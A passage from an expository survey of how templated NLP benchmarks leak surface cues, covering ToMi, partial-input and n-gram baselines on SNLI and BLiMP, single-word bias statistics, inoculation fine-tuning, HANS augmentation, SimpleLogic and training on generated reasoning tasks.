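The usual fix for unequal pools is to balance the labels within each filler, so that "judge", for example, is the right answer exactly as often as the wrong one. This removes cues from single words but not from combinations of words. In the passive generator, every noun and verb occurs equally often with both labels, yet the rule about the first nouns still predicts the label.

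The designer can go further by swapping only the two people's occupations, which changes the right answer from Servin to Kea while the names, their order and the last sentence stay the same. A model that always prefers the first name, or the more common one, will get one version right and the other wrong. It would still score 50% if the versions were scored separately, so a pair should count as correct only when both answers are right. *Back to Square One* (2021) scores pairs this way on two collections of pronoun questions, Winogrande and the Winograd Schema Challenge, which contain near-identical pairs with different answers. On Winogrande, a trained model was right on 71.5% of the single sentences but got both answers right in only 58.5% of the pairs. Guessing would get 25% of pairs right. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, a model that never saw the candidate answers still got 40% of pairs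 right, so swapping had not removed every cue.

Designers can also filter the pools, as Arodi and colleagues did to keep gender cues out of KITMUS. But they can only filter out cues they have thought of, and every deletion shrinks the vocabulary.

### ToMi, a repaired suite

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or know. Psychologists test it in children with the Sally-Anne task, in which Sally sees an object in one place and leaves, Anne moves it, and the child has to say where Sally will look. Nematzadeh, Burns and Grant (2018), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, generated a version of this task in the style of bAbI, an earlier collection of simple templated questions, and added second-order questions about what Anne thinks Sally believes. They also criticised an earlier dataset for counting a task as solved when a model answered a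 single question correctly. A model that always names the object's original location passes a question about Sally's false belief but fails one about where the object really is.

*Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reports that models trained on these stories tended to learn accidental patterns in the templates. For example, if Sally always leaves just before the object moves, a model can learn which sentence contains the answer without tracking what she saw. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (Le, Boureau and Nickel, 2019) introduced a revised suite, ToMi, to prevent this.

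The ToMi program picks two people, a room, an object and two containers, and decides at random who plays Sally. In the shortest stories, only two events follow, in random order: Anne moves the object from the basket to the box, and Sally leaves the room. If Sally leaves first, she still believes the object is in the basket, but if Anne moves the object first, Sally knows it is in the box. Two stories with the same sentences can therefore have different answers. Longer stories have three shuffled events, and Sally may come back or appear in another room.

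The program then inserts up to two movements by a third person and up to two irrelevant statements, such as one saying that someone likes the box. Shuffling produces some types of story more often than others, so the program tracks each character's beliefs, classifies each finished story as true belief, false belief or second-order false belief, and discards it if there are already enough of that type.

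These changes make the position of a sentence much less informative, but they leave a small set of possible plots. Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 on 6,000 ToMi examples, and it answered 98.5% of the test questions correctly. They then arranged the same six types of sentence into three new sets of stories. The score fell to 51% on stories with two moved objects, 68% on stories with three active people, and 32% on stories where one object moves three times among four containers. The model had scored 57% on this last set before fine-tuning, so any extra difficulty in the new plots doesn't explain the 32%.

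Random filling also produced some stories in which many readers disagreed with ToMi's answer. In one template, Oliver and Ethan are in the front yard, an object is in the basket, Ethan goes to the kitchen, and Oliver moves the object to another container. ToMi's answer to where Ethan thinks the object is now is always "basket", since he did not see the move. In a study of 20 online workers by Sclar and colleagues, 80% agreed with this answer when the object was a hat and the new container a box, but only 20% agreed when Oliver moved an apple to the pantry. A pantry is usually in or near a kitchen, so readers assumed that Ethan could see the apple arrive. The stories never state where the containers are, so Sclar and colleagues added a sentence that does. They also corrected wrong labels on some second-order questions.

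### Removing part of the input

One way to find cues is to delete something a reader needs and see whether a model can still answer. In the usual procedure, as Feng and colleagues describe it, researchers choose which part to keep, cut every training and test item down to that part, train a new model from scratch on the shortened items, and test it. They call the result a partial-input baseline. The KITMUS students who saw no knowledge text took a human version of this test.

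To check for surface cues in natural language inference data, researchers usually give a model only the hypothesis. The model can't tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise it hasn't seen, so it should do no better than chance. But on SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs with hypotheses written by online workers, a classifier built on BERT scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone, compared with 88.3% from both sentences and about 33% for guessing. The workers had used certain words when writing contradictions, for example, and the model learned to use those words as cues.

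If the model fails, that does not show that the data are clean. Feng and colleagues demonstrate this by adding a meaningless code word to each sentence. The premise gets A, C or E and the hypothesis gets B, D or F, according to this scheme:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| Premise has C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
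| Premise has E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word alone predicts the label, but the two together determine it. If the code words were the only cue, a model given only one of the sentences would score at chance, while a model given both could score 100% without understanding either.

A template can create the same situation by accident. For example, the pronoun might refer to the first person named whenever the last sentence says "happy to relax" and to the second whenever it says "glad to unwind". The last sentence alone doesn't reveal a name, and the introduction alone doesn't reveal which person is meant, so neither partial test detects the cue.

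Feng and colleagues also found a cue of this kind in real data. When they gave the SNLI model the last noun of the premise along with the hypothesis, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so the model solved about 15% of the items it had failed with the hypothesis alone. In one of these items, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". A camera doesn't contradict crying, but children near cameras in the training data are usually smiling.

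A model that could label items correctly from surface cues does not necessarily rely on them. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took SNLI items that a simple model had labelled correctly, in most cases probably thanks to cues, and rewrote the premise so that the right label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise about a lush green field but follows from one about the Sahara. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep its old answer and get every edited item wrong. A RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI data mostly used the premise, even though the cues were available. It got between 76% and 90% of the edited items right for five of the six kinds of label change, and 42% for the change from neutral to entailment.

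Recent models may need skill to score well even when they see only part of the input. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that models that reason before answering can often choose correctly when they see only the answer options. Sometimes they exploit an option that doesn't fit with the rest, which is a flaw in the test, but sometimes they infer the missing question and solve it. The score alone doesn't show which they did, so the paper recommends also reading the models' reasoning.

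### Running a model that is too simple

The second method keeps the whole test item but uses a weaker model. If a program that cannot represent grammar does well on a grammar test, a high score on that test is poor evidence of grammatical knowledge.

Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues looked for surface cues in BLiMP in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*. They questioned the idea that small language models can show how children learn grammar. One such model is BabyBERTa, trained on about 5 million tokens of speech addressed to children. Its developers also made Zorro, a test suite for BabyBERTa that imitates BLiMP with a simpler vocabulary and fewer paradigms.

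Vázquez Martínez and colleagues trained two simple 5-gram models on the same speech. These models predict each item in a sequence from the four before it. One works with words and the other with word classes, where "the cats annoy" becomes something like "article, plural noun, verb". Neither can connect words further apart than that or build sentence structure. The table shows the average scores in percent and the number of paradigms on which a simple model beat BabyBERTa.

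| Model | Zorro score | BLiMP score | Beat BabyBERTa on Zorro | Beat BabyBERTa on BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyBERTa | 78.9 | 60.7 | – | – |
| Word 5-gram | 63.4 | 50.7 | 8 of 23 | 18 of 67 |
| Word-class 5-gram | 57.6 | 37.9 | 8 of 23 | 10 of 67 |
| At least one of the two 5-grams | – | – | 11 of 23 | 23 of 67 |

The paper's text gives 21 instead of 23 for the last figure. That can't be right, because the detailed results list 65 of the 67 BLiMP paradigms and a 5-gram model is already ahead on 22 of them. The text also gives the word model's Zorro score as 78.91%, which is BabyBERTa's score, while the detailed results have 63.44%. The second error matters because the paper uses the number to show that Zorro is a much weaker test than BLiMP. The conclusion still holds with the correct score, since the word model scored about 13 points higher on Zorro than on BLiMP, and BabyBERTa about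 18 points higher.

The simple word model beat BabyBERTa on a third of BLiMP, but this is weaker evidence against the benchmark than it may seem because BabyBERTa scored low. Its average there was only about 11 points above chance, and on some paradigms it was far below chance. On one that tests where "ever" may appear, the word model won with 56% against 27%. The five paradigms where the word model scored 98% or more are stronger evidence, because a few neighbouring words are evidently enough to solve them. Two of the five test irregular verb forms, where this is not a flaw because the correct form after "had" depends on neighbouring words.

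The word-class model's average is probably low because "himself" and "herself" belong to the same class. The model therefore gives the same score to two sentences that differ only in this word, and a tie doesn't count as a success. The paper also reports that at least one of the two simple models was right 83.4% of the time on Zorro and 68.3% on BLiMP, both higher than BabyBERTa's scores. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues say that this isn't a fair comparison. The evidence is weak because at least one of two coin flips would give the right answer 75% of the time.

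The strongest example is subject-verb agreement. Four of BLiMP's six paradigms put the subject directly next to the verb, so a model that looks only at two neighbouring words can solve them. The other two put another noun in between, as in "The sister of the doctors waves". In all six, however, the subject is the first noun in the sentence, so a model could make the verb agree with the first noun without having any notion of a subject. Such a model would fail on items like "The doctors' sister waves", where the first noun is not the subject.

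The two harder paradigms are still useful because they detect models that base agreement on the nearest noun. BabyBERTa scored 29.0% and 35.6% on them, as a model would if it often did this. They do not rule out the other simple strategy.

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues then wrote a simple rule by hand for each paradigm, using only word positions, endings and the presence of particular words. The acceptable sentence is always the one whose third-to-last word is "the" on one Zorro paradigm, and the one that contains "more" or "fewer" on another. The rules averaged 94.0% on Zorro, with perfect scores on 14 paradigms, and 84.4% on BLiMP.

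These scores measure how uniform the sentences are, but they are weaker evidence of what a language model does with them. The researchers wrote the rules after seeing which sentences were acceptable. A language model isn't trained on the pairs, so it can't learn from them that the third-last word matters. It could still use the first-noun rule or a memory of common word sequences, since it can learn both from ordinary text. The paper claims only that it is hard to rule out that models use its handwritten rules.

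As an alternative, the paper recommends the LI-Adger dataset, whose examples come from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and from a syntax textbook by David Adger. It has 519 sentence types, with eight handwritten, plausible sentences for each. They illustrate 255 grammatical phenomena, nearly four times the number of paradigms in BLiMP. People rated each sentence on an open scale instead of choosing the better of two, so the ratings can show that a contrast is slight. For example, people rated "Sarah counted the change accurately" and "Sarah accurately counted the change" almost the same, although the source marks the second as unacceptable.

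The researchers formed 2,391 minimal pairs from this material. All the models were further from human performance than they were on BLiMP. A trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two before it, did as well as the BabyBERTa models when its scores were corrected for sentence length and word frequency, and it came close to a RoBERTa model trained on 10 million words. However, the trigram model was trained on 100 million words, and this much larger training set made up for its simplicity.

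The eight sentences of each type have the same structure but different words, so judgments that follow the structure should barely change among them. Human ratings varied by 0.288 standard deviations within a type. The neural models varied by 0.451 to 0.554, which suggests that particular words influenced them more. The trigram model varied by 0.331 with plain probabilities, closer to people than any neural model, but by 0.599 with corrected probabilities. Nobody thinks that a trigram model knows grammar as people do, so being close to people on this one measure is little evidence that a model does.

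Simple rules can come from a language model as well as from linguists. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave a language model sample items from eight theory-of-mind datasets and asked it to suggest shortcuts. They turned each suggestion into a short program and ran it on other items. A rule counted as a shortcut if it beat the better of random guessing and always giving the most common answer by at least 20 percentage points. Together with a check for telltale words, this method flagged four of the eight datasets. On Hi-ToM, which has questions as complicated as what one person thinks a second thinks a third thinks, a single rule was right 95% of the time. The rule gives the object's location at the moment the first person in the chain left, and uses no information about the other people.

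ToMi was also among the four, but the evidence that it contains surface cues is weaker. Zhong and colleagues report 75% for two rules, which name the last container if the question says "really" or "now" and the first one if it says "beginning". These questions ask where the object is or was, not what anyone believes, and the rules are close to the correct way of answering them. The result is a good reason to report the belief questions separately, but it doesn't show that surface cues reveal the answers to those questions.

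### Testing single words statistically

Both methods described so far find cues by showing that some model or rule can use them. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, look for cues in the data alone. They assume that in a test of language understanding, no single feature should give information about the label, and they call tasks that meet this strict standard competency problems. "Amazing" is usually a good sign in a movie review, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear after "not" or in a sarcastic remark. Under this standard, if two labels are equally common, each should have a probability of 0.5 given any one word.

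Real datasets miss the standard because people do not produce examples evenly. Suppose a writer thinks up sentences with "amazing", half of them positive and half negative. Whenever one is negative, the writer rejects it with probability r and starts again. Out of 200 such sentences, all 100 positive ones stay and 100 × (1 − r) negative ones stay. If x stands for the word and y for the positive label, the share of positive sentences among those that remain is

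p(y|x) = 100 / (100 + 100(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

This is 0.5 without rejection and approaches 1 as r approaches 1. The formula does not include the number of sentences, so collecting more data in the same way does not reduce the bias.

More data does make it easier to detect. If a word has no connection with the label, its share of positive examples in n occurrences will vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of √(0.25/n). The test statistic is the observed distance from 0.5 in these units:

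z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25/n).

Take a writer who rejects one negative sentence in ten, so r = 0.1. Then p = 1/1.9, or about 0.526. A common threshold is z = 2.58, which an unbiased word exceeds in one direction or the other about 1% of the time. Setting z to 2.58 and solving for n gives

n = 0.25 × (2.58 / 0.0263)² ≈ 2,400.

With 2,400 occurrences, the bias reaches the threshold on average, so the test still misses it about half the time. SNLI also has about 28,000 distinct words, so at a 1% error rate about 280 would look biased by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide the 1% by the number of words, which raises the threshold to about 5 and the number of occurrences needed to roughly 9,000.

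Even with this strict threshold, they found a very large number of biased words in SNLI. Earlier searches had ranked words by how strongly they predicted a label, which favors words like "nobody" that appear almost only in contradictions. The new test also catches frequent words that are only slightly associated with a label, such as "for" and "to" with neutral and "near" with entailment. Models trained on SNLI had learned these associations. Given a single word as input, a model assigned the associated label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the most biased words than for the least biased ones. One-word inputs are very unnatural, so the effect may differ in full sentences. *ToMATO* (2025) applied the same test to four benchmarks, mostly to show that its own items had the fewest biased words.

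z must be read differently on templated items because the formula assumes that the n occurrences are independent, and a program that writes 1,000 items from one template copies one decision 1,000 times. Suppose a word occurs in five templates of 1,000 items each, and four of the templates are labelled entailment. Then p is 0.8 and n is 5,000, which gives a z of about 42. If each template counts once, n is 5 and z is 1.3, which could easily be due to chance.

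Whether to count items or templates depends on the question. The word does predict the label in the finished suite, and a model trained on part of the suite could score 80% on the items that contain it. But the z of 42 gives almost no evidence about whether the designer has a habit that would show up again in new templates. Answering that question requires counting templates. A designer can also avoid the problem by generating equal numbers of items with each label for every word, which makes z exactly zero.

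Editing existing items can reduce such cues too, depending on how often the edits change the label. Gardner and colleagues show that, under strong assumptions about independence, an edited set made from biased data is unbiased in practice only if the edits change the label about half the time. In a set of yes-or-no questions, edits changed the label 43% of the time for the median word, and most of the bias disappeared. In a set of movie reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many biased words as the originals. If "amazing" stays in a review that turns from positive to negative, it becomes a cue for the opposite label. A suite of minimal pairs avoids this because it keeps both versions, so any word they share occurs once with each label.

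### How far to balance

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, doubt that balancing can ever solve the problem. One of their examples is a tiny training set for sentiment:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set meets the standard of Gardner and colleagues. But a model can still memorise that "very good" is positive, and it will then misjudge "not very good". Balancing single words is therefore not enough, and the same argument applies to balancing pairs, groups of three and so on.

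But balancing pairs of words would require a second copy of "very good" with the label "negative", and a copy of each of the other three with its label reversed, which would leave nothing to learn. In general, if every combination of words up to the length of the longest text occurs equally often with each label, the labels are random. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing could remove all the cues and still leave enough signal to learn from.

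They also doubt that anyone should look for it. People routinely rely on default assumptions, such as that someone who gets a gift is happy. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, but a reader without them would understand very little, since most texts leave such things unstated. A model trained on equal numbers of happy and unhappy recipients would learn neither as the default.

Filtering out examples that are easy for current models has not kept datasets hard for long. The first models tested on HellaSWAG, a filtered set of commonsense questions, scored 47%, and later ones reached 93%. Schwartz and Stanovsky interpret this as an arms race in which larger models pick up ever subtler cues, although some of the rise may be real progress.

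Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument is about training sets, but a diagnostic suite can test a model without training it. If the model hasn't seen labelled items, balanced items test whether it can set aside its expectations about gifts when the text contradicts them, without erasing those expectations. The model also can't learn accidental patterns that exist only in the suite. Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend moving from large-scale fine-tuning to tests with few or no training examples. This reply doesn't apply to suites that train the models they test, as KITMUS does, and it is weaker if solved examples in the prompt share a cue with the test items.

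Even a pure test can't balance everything, because the same text can't have two right answers. In KITMUS, the answer can't be predicted from the name, the occupation or the last sentence alone. It depends on their combination, because "astronomer" goes with "studying the stars" and "architect" does not. If the items paired the stars with architects as often as with astronomers, they would no longer test background knowledge. But in a test of whether a model can follow a text about an astronomer who designs houses, the same association would be a cue, and the test's designer would have to balance it.

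## What models learn when they are trained on templated items

On KITMUS texts with two people, BERT4Coref scored 43% before training on the suite and 99% afterwards. Both scores are hard to interpret. The first may be low because the format was unfamiliar, and the second may be high because the model learned how the program writes its texts from the 2,000 it trained on. Arodi and colleagues kept the names, jobs and templates of the test items out of the training items, which rules out memorised answers, but the model could still have learned a method that works only on this program's output.

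### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, use the change in scores as a diagnosis. They start with a model that has trained on an ordinary dataset and does much worse on a challenge suite. They train it further on a few items from the suite, 1,000 at most, and stop once its accuracy on the original data has gone five rounds without improving. Then they test it again on both. The outcome can take three forms:

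| Accuracy on the suite | Accuracy on the original test | What Liu and colleagues infer |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to about the original level | Stays the same | The original training data lacked this kind of item |
| Stays low | Stays the same | The model has a weakness that a little practice doesn't cure |
| Rises or stays low | Falls | The suite and the original data conflict, for example because their surface cues differ |

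They tried this on five suites that Naik and colleagues made in 2018 by automatically altering MNLI items. The models were ESIM and DA, which McCoy and colleagues also tested on HANS. One suite adds "and true is true" to every hypothesis, and another adds "and false is not true". With only 100 training items, ESIM recovered more than 90% of the lost accuracy on each of these two suites and did no worse on MNLI. So few items can't have taught it much about meaning, but it may have learned to ignore a phrase that appears in every item.

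Training on templated items helped little with misspelled words, even for a version of ESIM that also takes the letters of each word as input. It also helped little with padded premises, but ESIM had lost only 2.5 points on that suite before this training. A lack of improvement is weak evidence that a model cannot learn to handle such items, because 1,000 training items may be too few.

The suite on numerical reasoning asks, for instance, whether someone with 350 pounds of cement has less than 750 pounds. Naik and colleagues had concluded that the model they tested could not reason about numbers. ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 items and DA after 750, but both got clearly worse on MNLI. Liu and colleagues then found three rules that solve most of the suite without comparing any numbers:

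- If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction". This is right for all 1,235 such items.
- If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral". This is right for 2,532 of 2,664 items.
- Otherwise, answer "entailment". This is right for 2,466 of the remaining 3,697 items.

Together the rules get 6,233 of 7,596 items (82%) right. They would do badly on ordinary text, which explains why a model that learned similar rules lost accuracy on MNLI.

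Adversarial SQuAD, a reading comprehension suite, gave a similar result. A program adds a misleading sentence to the end of each passage. For a question about a quarterback who was 38 in one Super Bowl, the added sentence describes another quarterback in an invented "Champ Bowl". After training on 400 items, a model called BiDAF had closed more than 60% of the gap, but its score on the original passages fell by 7%. Liu and colleagues think it exploited the fixed position of the misleading sentence. Ignoring the last sentence works in this suite, but in an ordinary passage that sentence may contain the answer.

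*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) applied the method to inferences from tables and found the same trade-off. After training on 100 to 300 altered items, the model did better on altered items and worse on the original tests.

The method also needs a suite with fairly balanced labels. If every item is a contradiction, as in another of the suites by Naik and colleagues, the model will learn to always answer "contradiction".

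### Practising on one kind of item and testing on another

A model that recovers may have learned the phenomenon or only the suite. To find out which, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, made the training items differ from the test items in one respect at a time. They studied the dative alternation, as in "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him", and the comparison of numbers, where a sentence saying that there are three apples on the table entails that there are more than two.

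They made their templates from real sentences, taking premises from MNLI, replacing at least four phrases in each with slots, and paying online workers to write fillings. With six fillings for each slot, 28 dative templates gave 91,000 items and 30 number templates gave 602,000.

A BERT model trained only on MNLI got 99.9% of the entailed dative items right but only 2.3% of the contradictions, much the same one-sided pattern as on HANS. Training on up to 4,000 dative items raised its score on the contradictions to 90%. The number items took about 10,000 examples, and accuracy on MNLI fell by up to 6.5%. Both results looked like success because the test items came from templates that the model had not been trained on.

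The controlled comparisons had more mixed results. For datives, a new verb made little difference, but a model trained on short, simple sentences did worse on complex sentences than a model trained on complex ones.

When BERT compared numbers, the complexity of the sentence hardly mattered, but the range of the numbers did. After training on numbers from 30 to 49, BERT scored below 70% on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299, even with 20,000 training items. A range of 20 numbers has only 400 ordered pairs, so 20,000 items give an average of 50 for each pair. Rozen and colleagues suspect that BERT mostly memorised the pairs. If the slot pool had contained only numbers from 30 to 49, BERT would have appeared able to compare numbers.

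### Adding HANS-like items to the training data

McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new items from the 30 HANS templates, added them to the MNLI training data and retrained their four models. BERT and ESIM then scored 99% or 100% on every part of HANS and did no worse on MNLI. DA, which can't use word order, got only 26% of the non-entailed overlap items right.

McCoy and colleagues checked whether the models had just memorised the templates by repeating the training five times, each time leaving out six templates and testing on those. The table shows some of BERT's results.

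| Withheld template | Right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | Non-entailment | 100% |
| The doctor that thanked the lawyer called the artist → The lawyer called the artist | Non-entailment | 93% |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor → The senators ran | Non-entailment | 100% |
| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors → The banker ran | Entailment | 3% |
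| The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | Non-entailment | 0% |
| The authors were supported by the tourists → The tourists supported the authors | Entailment | 0% |

The 100% for "unless" is weak evidence that BERT had learned what the word means. The "because" template was missing from the same training run, and BERT answered "non-entailment" to nearly all items of both kinds. It either had not learned that the two words differ or did not use the difference.

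BERT failed on the passives in a different way. Each of the two runs kept one passive template in training and withheld the other, and BERT gave every withheld item the label of the passive template kept in training. It had probably learned that a passive premise always goes with that label.

McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on an outside set of comparison items, which used different words and often absurd sentences about cats and dogs. The training raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed items from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. They suggest that it helped more with short sentences because most HANS sentences are short.

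In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) created training examples by swapping the subject and object of MNLI sentences, and used no HANS templates in training. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They labelled the swapped sentence as not following from the original. The swapped sentences were often silly, and the labels were sometimes wrong.

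Training BERT with 1,215 of these swapped pairs raised its accuracy on non-entailed overlap items in HANS from 28% to 73%, while its MNLI score stayed at 84%. These figures happen to match those from the outside test. Accuracy also rose on constructions that the swaps did not contain, going from 41% to 89% on items with prepositional phrases, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors". Randomly shuffled sentences had no such effect.

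Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already represented subjects and objects but had not learned from MNLI that they matter for inference. Their result is better evidence of general learning than a high score after training on HANS itself, because the added training sentences came from a different source than the test. However, accuracy on passives reached only 13%, and it was 1% when passive sentences were added to the training data instead.

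### SimpleLogic: near-perfect scores without the right method

BERT's failures on passives do not show whether it could have learned the right method. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) avoids this uncertainty with SimpleLogic, a set of problems simple enough for the paper to prove that BERT can represent the solution.

Each item lists facts and rules about Alice and asks whether another fact follows. In one item, Alice is shiny, tender and lonely, and the question is whether she is dull. She is, because the rules include "If lonely, then tame", "If tame, then friendly" and "If friendly, then dull". The difficulty is finding these three rules among more than sixty.

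Each item uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150 and has at most four times as many rules as adjectives. Each rule has one to three conditions, and reaching the answer takes zero to six steps. The wording follows one fixed template and the meanings of the adjectives don't matter, so a model needs no background knowledge to answer.

The right method is forward chaining, which starts with the facts, applies every rule whose conditions all hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats. Zhang and colleagues set BERT's parameters by hand so that the first layer parses the text and each later layer performs one round of forward chaining.

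Within a layer, BERT's attention mechanism looks for each condition among the facts established so far. It returns a value between 0.8 and 1 if the condition holds and between 0 and 0.2 if it doesn't. The layer then combines the values a, b and c for a rule's three conditions, with dummy conditions that always hold if the rule has fewer:

10 × [ReLU(a + b + c − 2.3) − ReLU(a + b + c − 2.4)]

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. If all three conditions hold, the sum is at least 2.4 and the result is 10 × 0.1 = 1, so the conclusion holds too. If any condition fails, the sum is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. With n layers, BERT can solve every item that takes up to n − 2 steps. The standard version has 12 layers, and with the hand-set parameters it solved every item of up to ten steps.

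Zhang and colleagues then let BERT learn from examples. They could not draw evenly from all possible items, because more than 99.99% of those have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. They used two other sampling methods:

- Rule-priority sampling picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules evenly, writes random facts and rules, and then works out the answer.
- Label-priority sampling first decides at random which adjectives are true of Alice, and then writes random facts and rules that fit.

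Either method can produce any item in the problem space. Each supplied 560,000 items, 80,000 for each number of steps. The table shows BERT's percentage accuracy for each number of steps. Random guessing between the two answers would score about 50%.

| Training items | Test items | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
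| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Label-priority variant | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

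Forward chaining works equally well however the items are sampled, so a model that had learned it would not fail when the sampling method changed. Training on both kinds of items seemed to solve the problem, but accuracy at six steps fell to 55.2% when Zhang and colleagues altered label-priority sampling slightly so that answers tended to have more alternative proofs.

### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

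Adding a rule to an item can make a new conclusion provable but cannot undo a proof, so randomly generated items with more rules more often have the answer "true". With rule-priority sampling, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of the items with 38 rules and for 92.7% of those with 80.

Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency with label-priority sampling and with even sampling from the whole space. It comes from logic, so a designer can avoid it only by deliberately working against it. But its strength varies with the sampling method, so a model that relies on it will make mistakes when the method changes.

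Other counts also predict the answer. "True" is more likely when an item has more facts and less likely when its rules have more conditions, because those rules are harder to satisfy.

The single-word tests used to find cues in datasets would miss these counts, but a designer who has thought of one can balance it. Of the 2,322 rule-priority items with 80 rules, only about 170 are false. Keeping those and an equal number of true ones leaves 339. In general, if the rarer answer has a share m, balancing keeps a share of 2m. To end up with as many items as before, the program must generate

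k = 1 / (2m)

times as many. Zhang and colleagues balanced the answers for items with up to 80 rules, which meant generating 5.6 million items in 20 hours on a 40-core processor. Going up to 110 rules would have taken ten times as long.

The balanced items showed that BERT had been using the number of rules as a cue. The model trained on ordinary rule-priority items scored 95.5% on six-step items of the same kind but 88.3% on balanced ones. Training on balanced items raised its six-step score on label-priority items from 57.3% to 68.1%. That is still poor for a problem BERT can represent perfectly, so the number of rules was only one of the cues.

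Balancing several counts together quickly becomes expensive:

| Items to balance | Share with the answer "true" | Times as many items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| 15 facts and an average of about 2.7 adjectives per rule | 97.5% | 20.0 |
| The same, with 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

The average in the table includes the adjectives on both sides of a rule and counts each fact as a rule with one adjective. The table gives only a minimum for how many more items must be generated, because each row covers a single combination of values and others may be more lopsided. A program this simple can generate 56 times as many items. The stronger part of the argument is that the number of items to generate grows roughly exponentially as counts are added, and nobody can list all the counts and combinations that a model might use.

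Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing every such feature is infeasible. They experimented with a BERT model, which has to answer directly. A model that writes out its steps could carry out forward chaining, but the monotonic relation between rules and answers would still be in the data.

### Generated tasks as training material

Researchers now usually test language models without training them on the task, so the unfamiliar format is a problem again. Developers have also started to train models on generated tasks, so a model's training data may already include items similar to those in a new suite.

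The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Template generators suit this method well because they supply unlimited problems and a way to check the answers.

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley et al., 2025) provides more than 100 such generators, for tasks from algebra to games. In its experiments, a small Qwen model was trained on one group of tasks and tested on another. Training on algorithmic tasks raised the model's algebra score from 24% to 53% and its geometry score from 1% to 23%. Training on algebra or games slightly lowered its score on ARC, a set of visual puzzles in text form.

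These tests still came from the same library, and gains on outside mathematics tests were uneven. After training on generated mathematics, Qwen's score on the MATH benchmark rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, but a Llama model gained only 1.1 points. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, both models gained half a point, well within the margin of error.

The number of different generators seems to matter more than the number of items. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 generators by hand, each of which produces harder problems as the model improves. They trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of them and tested on 50 others. Training on more generators consistently gave better results, although a single generator could have produced unlimited problems.

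With all 400, a model that had stopped improving on its original training data gained an average of 3.37 points across six outside benchmarks. Continuing the original training instead gained 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computing power.

Earlier work on turning requests into database queries found a similar result. Oren, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Finding needles in a haystack*, trained a model first on generated requests and then on a small set written by people. They tested it on human-written requests whose queries had structures absent from the training data. Without generated requests, the model got 20.1% right. Adding a million randomly chosen generated requests raised accuracy to 37.7%, while adding only 5,000 chosen for varied structure raised it above 40%.

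Training on fictional worlds can also help with real text. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on simple templated texts improved models' answers on several sets of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. The training also improved their scores on CofCA and SynthWorlds. Training on real questions of the same kind still worked better.

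In *GlyphBench* (2026), practice on 100 game tasks improved a model's reasoning on 31 outside tasks more than practice on 100 mathematics or 100 programming problems did. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) likewise found that practice on logic puzzles often improved mathematics.

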